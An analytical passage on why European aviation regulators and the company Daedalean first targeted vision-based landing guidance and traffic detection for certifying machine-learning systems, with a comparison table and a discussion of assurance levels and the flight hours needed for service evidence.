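Automated taxiing reached EASA later, through the regulator's partnership with Boeing. In demonstrations at a NASA site in California, a single-engine Cessna taxied on a runway with its pilots largely hands-off while engineers sent commands from a trailer (Boeing, 2025). The demonstrations were meant to establish what regulators should require of such systems, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

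### What set the two functions apart

The comparison makes it easier to judge the reasons that the participants did not give, or gave only in passing.

| Candidate | Source of the right answer | Value as advice to a pilot | Status around 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | Surveyed runways, recorded positions and people's labels | High | Daedalean product in development |
| Traffic detection | People's labels and planned encounters | High | Daedalean product in development |
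| ACAS Xu networks | A complete table | Low, as the system is for unmanned aircraft | Research |
| Sign classifier | People's labels and known sign positions | Modest | Hypothetical system |
| Centreline following | The aircraft's measured position | Low | Boeing experiment |

One likely reason is that nobody can write these functions accurately enough as explicit rules. Cima and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote, where they describe supervised learning as a way to approximate functions that "cannot be easily implemented". This reason explains why ACAS Xu was a poor model, but it also applies to signs. It applies less to centrelines, which a conventional program on one experimental aircraft could follow well enough to check the network.

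Another advantage is that a fixed network can process each image on its own, so testers don't have to consider earlier images. This helps explain why the first guidance covered only fixed networks, but it doesn't explain why EASA and Daedalean began with landing, because all the camera candidates share this advantage.

Having a right answer that can be measured explains the choice even less. The right answer is easier to measure for ACAS Xu and centreline following, and traffic detection is probably the hardest of the five. An aircraft that transmits no signal leaves no record of where it was, so developers must either hire a second aircraft to fly past the camera or have people search the images for specks.

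The pilot's role explains more of the choice, because failures are graded as less hazardous when a pilot is watching. A pilot can easily check a runway outline against the view outside, but can't easily confirm that an empty traffic display is correct. Sign reading allows the same check as a runway outline at lower risk, but landing guidance and traffic detection also provide information that a pilot might pay for.

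The best explanation for why runway and traffic detection came first is that Daedalean was already building both products. Balduzzi and colleagues list landing guidance among the project goals as an example "proposed by Daedalean", and Cima and colleagues mention that traffic detection is one of the company's products. A regulator that learns through partnerships can study only the projects its partners bring. If Boeing had signed a contract with EASA in 2019, the first study's running example could easily have been a taxiway.

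Daedalean's plans can't fully explain why runway and traffic detection came first, because Airbus independently began work on vision-based landing in 2018. Daedalean's role was more important for traffic detection than for runway detection.

### From advice to autonomy

One objection to starting with these functions is that regulators would first approve the technology for the flights that need it least. The functions look approvable because a pilot is watching and the weather is good, but several of the uses that motivate them lack one or both of these conditions. Bougacha and colleagues list single-pilot airliners and pilot incapacitation among the reasons for visual landing. According to I-Connect007, the Munich researchers wanted automatic landing at small airports partly because aircraft there can't fly in poor visibility.

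Cima and colleagues keep the same limits of daylight and good visibility for full autonomy, so the only change is the removal of the pilot. An operator could fly a pilotless aircraft only on clear days, but an emergency system must work in any weather because a pilot could collapse in any weather.

The absence of a pilot is the harder problem. Cima and colleagues require the flight computer to respond when the traffic system reports that poor light or a fault has degraded it, for example by restoring a larger safety margin. This replaces the pilot for failures the system can report, but not when the network misses an aircraft while reporting normal operation.

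The usual reply is that developers and regulators can raise assurance in steps. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) describes how EASA planned its work this way, with a timetable that starts with assistance to people and runs to 2035. The sign classifier's safety monitor illustrates an intermediate step, because the pilot can override its braking.

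*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports an upgrade of that system from level D to level C, partly through "architectural mitigation", in which other parts of the system limit the effect of the network's errors. Dmitriev and colleagues had earlier suggested using two dissimilar components, each developed to level D, in a system that needs level C. This is a legitimate way to make a system safer, but it doesn't produce stronger evidence about either network. Reaching level A by repeating this step would require more and more independent components, and cameras looking at the same scene are not very independent.

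Developers can also limit a runway detector to certain airports at first and add more later. Durand and colleagues train their detector on every runway that the aircraft will use, which they call "healthy overfitting", and aim for level C. This avoids the problem that Daedalean had with new runways. A cargo operator with a fixed set of airports could add them one at a time. Traffic detection has no equivalent, because nobody can photograph in advance every aircraft that might appear.

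Service experience is the most valuable thing an advisory product could contribute, but it takes many flight hours to show that dangerous misses are rare. Suppose 1,000 light aircraft carry an approved traffic display and each flies 200 hours a year, so the fleet flies 200,000 hours a year. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous misses occur less than once in a million hours, the fleet would need to fly about three million hours without a dangerous miss, which would take 15 years. Showing the same for the airliner target of once in a billion hours would take 15,000 years.

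Even the 15-year figure holds only if somebody notices every miss. If the display misses a glider and the pilot sees it in time, the system has no record of the miss, and the pilot may not report it. Comparing the display with transponder signals would reveal some misses, but only of aircraft that other equipment can already detect. Landing guidance is much easier to check in service, because software can compare the guidance on every approach with GPS and the runway's known position.
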